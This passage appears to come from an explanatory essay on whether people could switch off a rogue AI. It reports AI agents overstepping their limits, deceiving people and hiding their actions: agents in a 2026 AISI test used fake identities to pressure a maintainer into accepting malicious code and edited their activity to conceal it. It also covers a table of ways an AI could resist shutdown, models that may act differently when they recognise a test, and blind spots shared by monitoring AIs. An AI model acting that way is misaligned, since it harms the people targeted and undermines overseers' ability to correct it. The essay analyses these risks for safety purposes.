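| Making money on financial markets | To some extent, but its competitors would be using AI too |
| Persuading and impersonating people | Largely, though deceiving many people for years is much harder than deceiving one person once |
| Breaking into military and other critical networks | To some extent, depending on the defences |
| Keeping back-up copies of itself | Largely, if it can get suitable computers |
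| Becoming so embedded in essential services that a shutdown would do great harm | Yes, because people would do most of the embedding |
| Foreseeing every attempt to shut it down | Probably not, because its opponents could sometimes outthink it |

The reply therefore partly holds. Weaker systems could make a shutdown slow, expensive and unpopular, though they couldn't guarantee that it would fail. People might accept a month without the internet if they were sure that the alternative was permanent disempowerment, but they might not be sure until the system had become even harder to remove.

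Swoboda and colleagues think the best chance to intervene comes before anyone builds a superintelligence. But people might not recognise the dangerous system in advance or agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. With weaker systems, there may be no obvious last moment to stop, because companies will already be using them for ordinary work. However, people will have more experience of how these systems fail.

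The paper treats existential risk as mainly the risk of extinction and describes Carlsmith's scenarios as ending in extinction, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require extinction. Even if the checkpoints argument is convincing about extinction, it leaves open whether people would intervene in time to keep power.

### Switching off an AI that has already spread

RAND has also explored a question close to Schmidt's. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council responding to a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide.

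The players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of these responses were incompatible. Many thought present capabilities wouldn't be enough, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. They also pointed out that most people who understand AI work for private companies, so the government would need the companies' help even to find out what it was dealing with.

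The scenario casts doubt on Schmidt's assumption that people who notice an attack will know what to turn off. An AI could benefit from a week of confusion, or from two governments blaming each other, without being superintelligent. The scenario doesn't show that AI could spread so widely, because that is one of its premises.

Smith and colleagues report that the players wanted faster ways to analyse AI systems, better-protected infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. A government could prepare all of these beforehand, so the exercise is more useful for identifying what to fix than for predicting defeat.

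### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed data leaving one of its test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had been testing seven models on simulated computer networks across 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs.

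AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to use fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment.

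One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. This is a small example of the coordination Karnofsky's argument assumes, although these agents were cooperating on a task AISI had given them, not a plan to take power.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. No agent tried to break out of the isolated machines into AISI's own systems.

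AISI stopped the tests and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July and went unnoticed for up to three days. Staff found it through general security monitoring because they had no system for watching the agents as they worked. AISI admits that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### What people did about it

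AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. It also announced tighter limits on internet access, as well as monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

Anthropic first responded by calling for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said the company was analysing the incident in depth, and stressed that the model had deliberately been run without its usual safeguards. In October the company was harsher about its model, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

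AISI's report left open whether the agent had thought it was in a fictional test. In October, AISI reported that when it replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce how often it attacked. Yet when AISI asked separately, Mythos 5 often said that attacking would be harmful.

The replay suggests that a model can give the right moral answer in conversation and still act against it, which is a problem for some of Thorstad's evidence. Thorstad asked an older model, GPT-4o, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. He takes the refusal as a sign that language models are less likely to misread their instructions so badly.

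On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems, and it later counted a fourth. Anthropic says that in all four, an outside partner's test was connected to the internet by mistake, while Claude had been told it was in a simulation. The company then used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts from its records and found no other cases as serious.

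Testing before release can also miss worrying behaviour. Anthropic reviewed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, while people were monitoring the model in use. People will therefore often have to correct a system after it has started work.

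Governments moved more slowly than the engineers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the incidents had "rattled policymakers" and raised questions about liability, disclosure and containment. The Next Web (October 2026), in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, said that by mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the law. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

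Stopping the agents took an hour, and more than four months passed before a formal investigation began. Those times aren't bad for incidents that apparently did little harm, but they would be poor if stopping a dangerous system required a new law or an international agreement.

### Why contained incidents fit both sides' predictions

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems. The July incident is arguably a small example, because the agent gathered accounts and tried to influence people in ways that nobody had intended. But it did so to finish a task, and there is no sign that it was seeking lasting power.

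People caught the agents, stopped them within an hour and improved the safeguards. Those who expect correction to work can cite this as evidence, but it is also compatible with correction failing against stronger systems. Carlsmith expects people to catch weak systems misbehaving but worries about what happens later.

Suppose the optimist thought there was a 95% chance that people would contain an incident like this one, and the pessimist thought the chance was 90%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two views should have 51% confidence in the optimist's view after seeing the incident contained. We learn a lot from the incident about what present models will do, but very little about which side is right on premise 5.

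The record of incidents also has a selection effect, because any system that avoided notice would be missing from it. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which should help, but the audit can find only behaviour that was recorded.

How newer models behave when they are confident that nobody is testing them could separate the two views better. If developers fixed the cause of the July behaviour, these models should behave well even then. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have better values or may just be better at recognising a test. AISI also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that oversight of frontier models is getting harder.

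It would also help to know whether safety margins are growing. The optimists would have good evidence if a more capable model tried the same thing next year and an automatic barrier stopped it at once. A series of near misses that depended on one alert volunteer would support the pessimists, even if all of them ended well.

### Defenders with AI of their own

People would have other AI systems to help them against a rogue AI, and Bales points out that even less sophisticated ones could narrow the gap between people and the rogue system. Defenders would also start with nearly all the computers, money and weapons. A rogue system only slightly better than theirs would probably lose if they found it early and their own AI kept working for them.

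A second monitoring system might not always catch what the first one misses. If two systems each miss 10% of attacks for unrelated reasons, only 1% of attacks will get past both, but if the second is a copy of the first with the same blind spots, 10% will. Anthropic's use of Claude to check Claude's transcripts shows how easily this can happen. Such checking is still much better than none, since no group of people could read 9.2 million transcripts quickly, but it is less reassuring if the checking model shares the fault.

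A shared fault could also lead the defending AI to help the attacker. The agents in AISI's tests used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them, though nobody had told them to cooperate. Defenders could reduce this risk by using models from different developers, provided the developers hadn't trained them in much the same way.

The advantage can also fail if safe systems are much less capable than unsafe ones, or if people take too long to act on a warning. AI might detect an attack in seconds, but officials might take hours to agree on a response. Governments could avoid the delay by letting defensive AI act alone, but they would then depend on it when they most needed to be able to switch AI off. Players in RAND's exercise wanted secure communications and back-up systems for critical infrastructure, which would be most useful if people could run them without AI.
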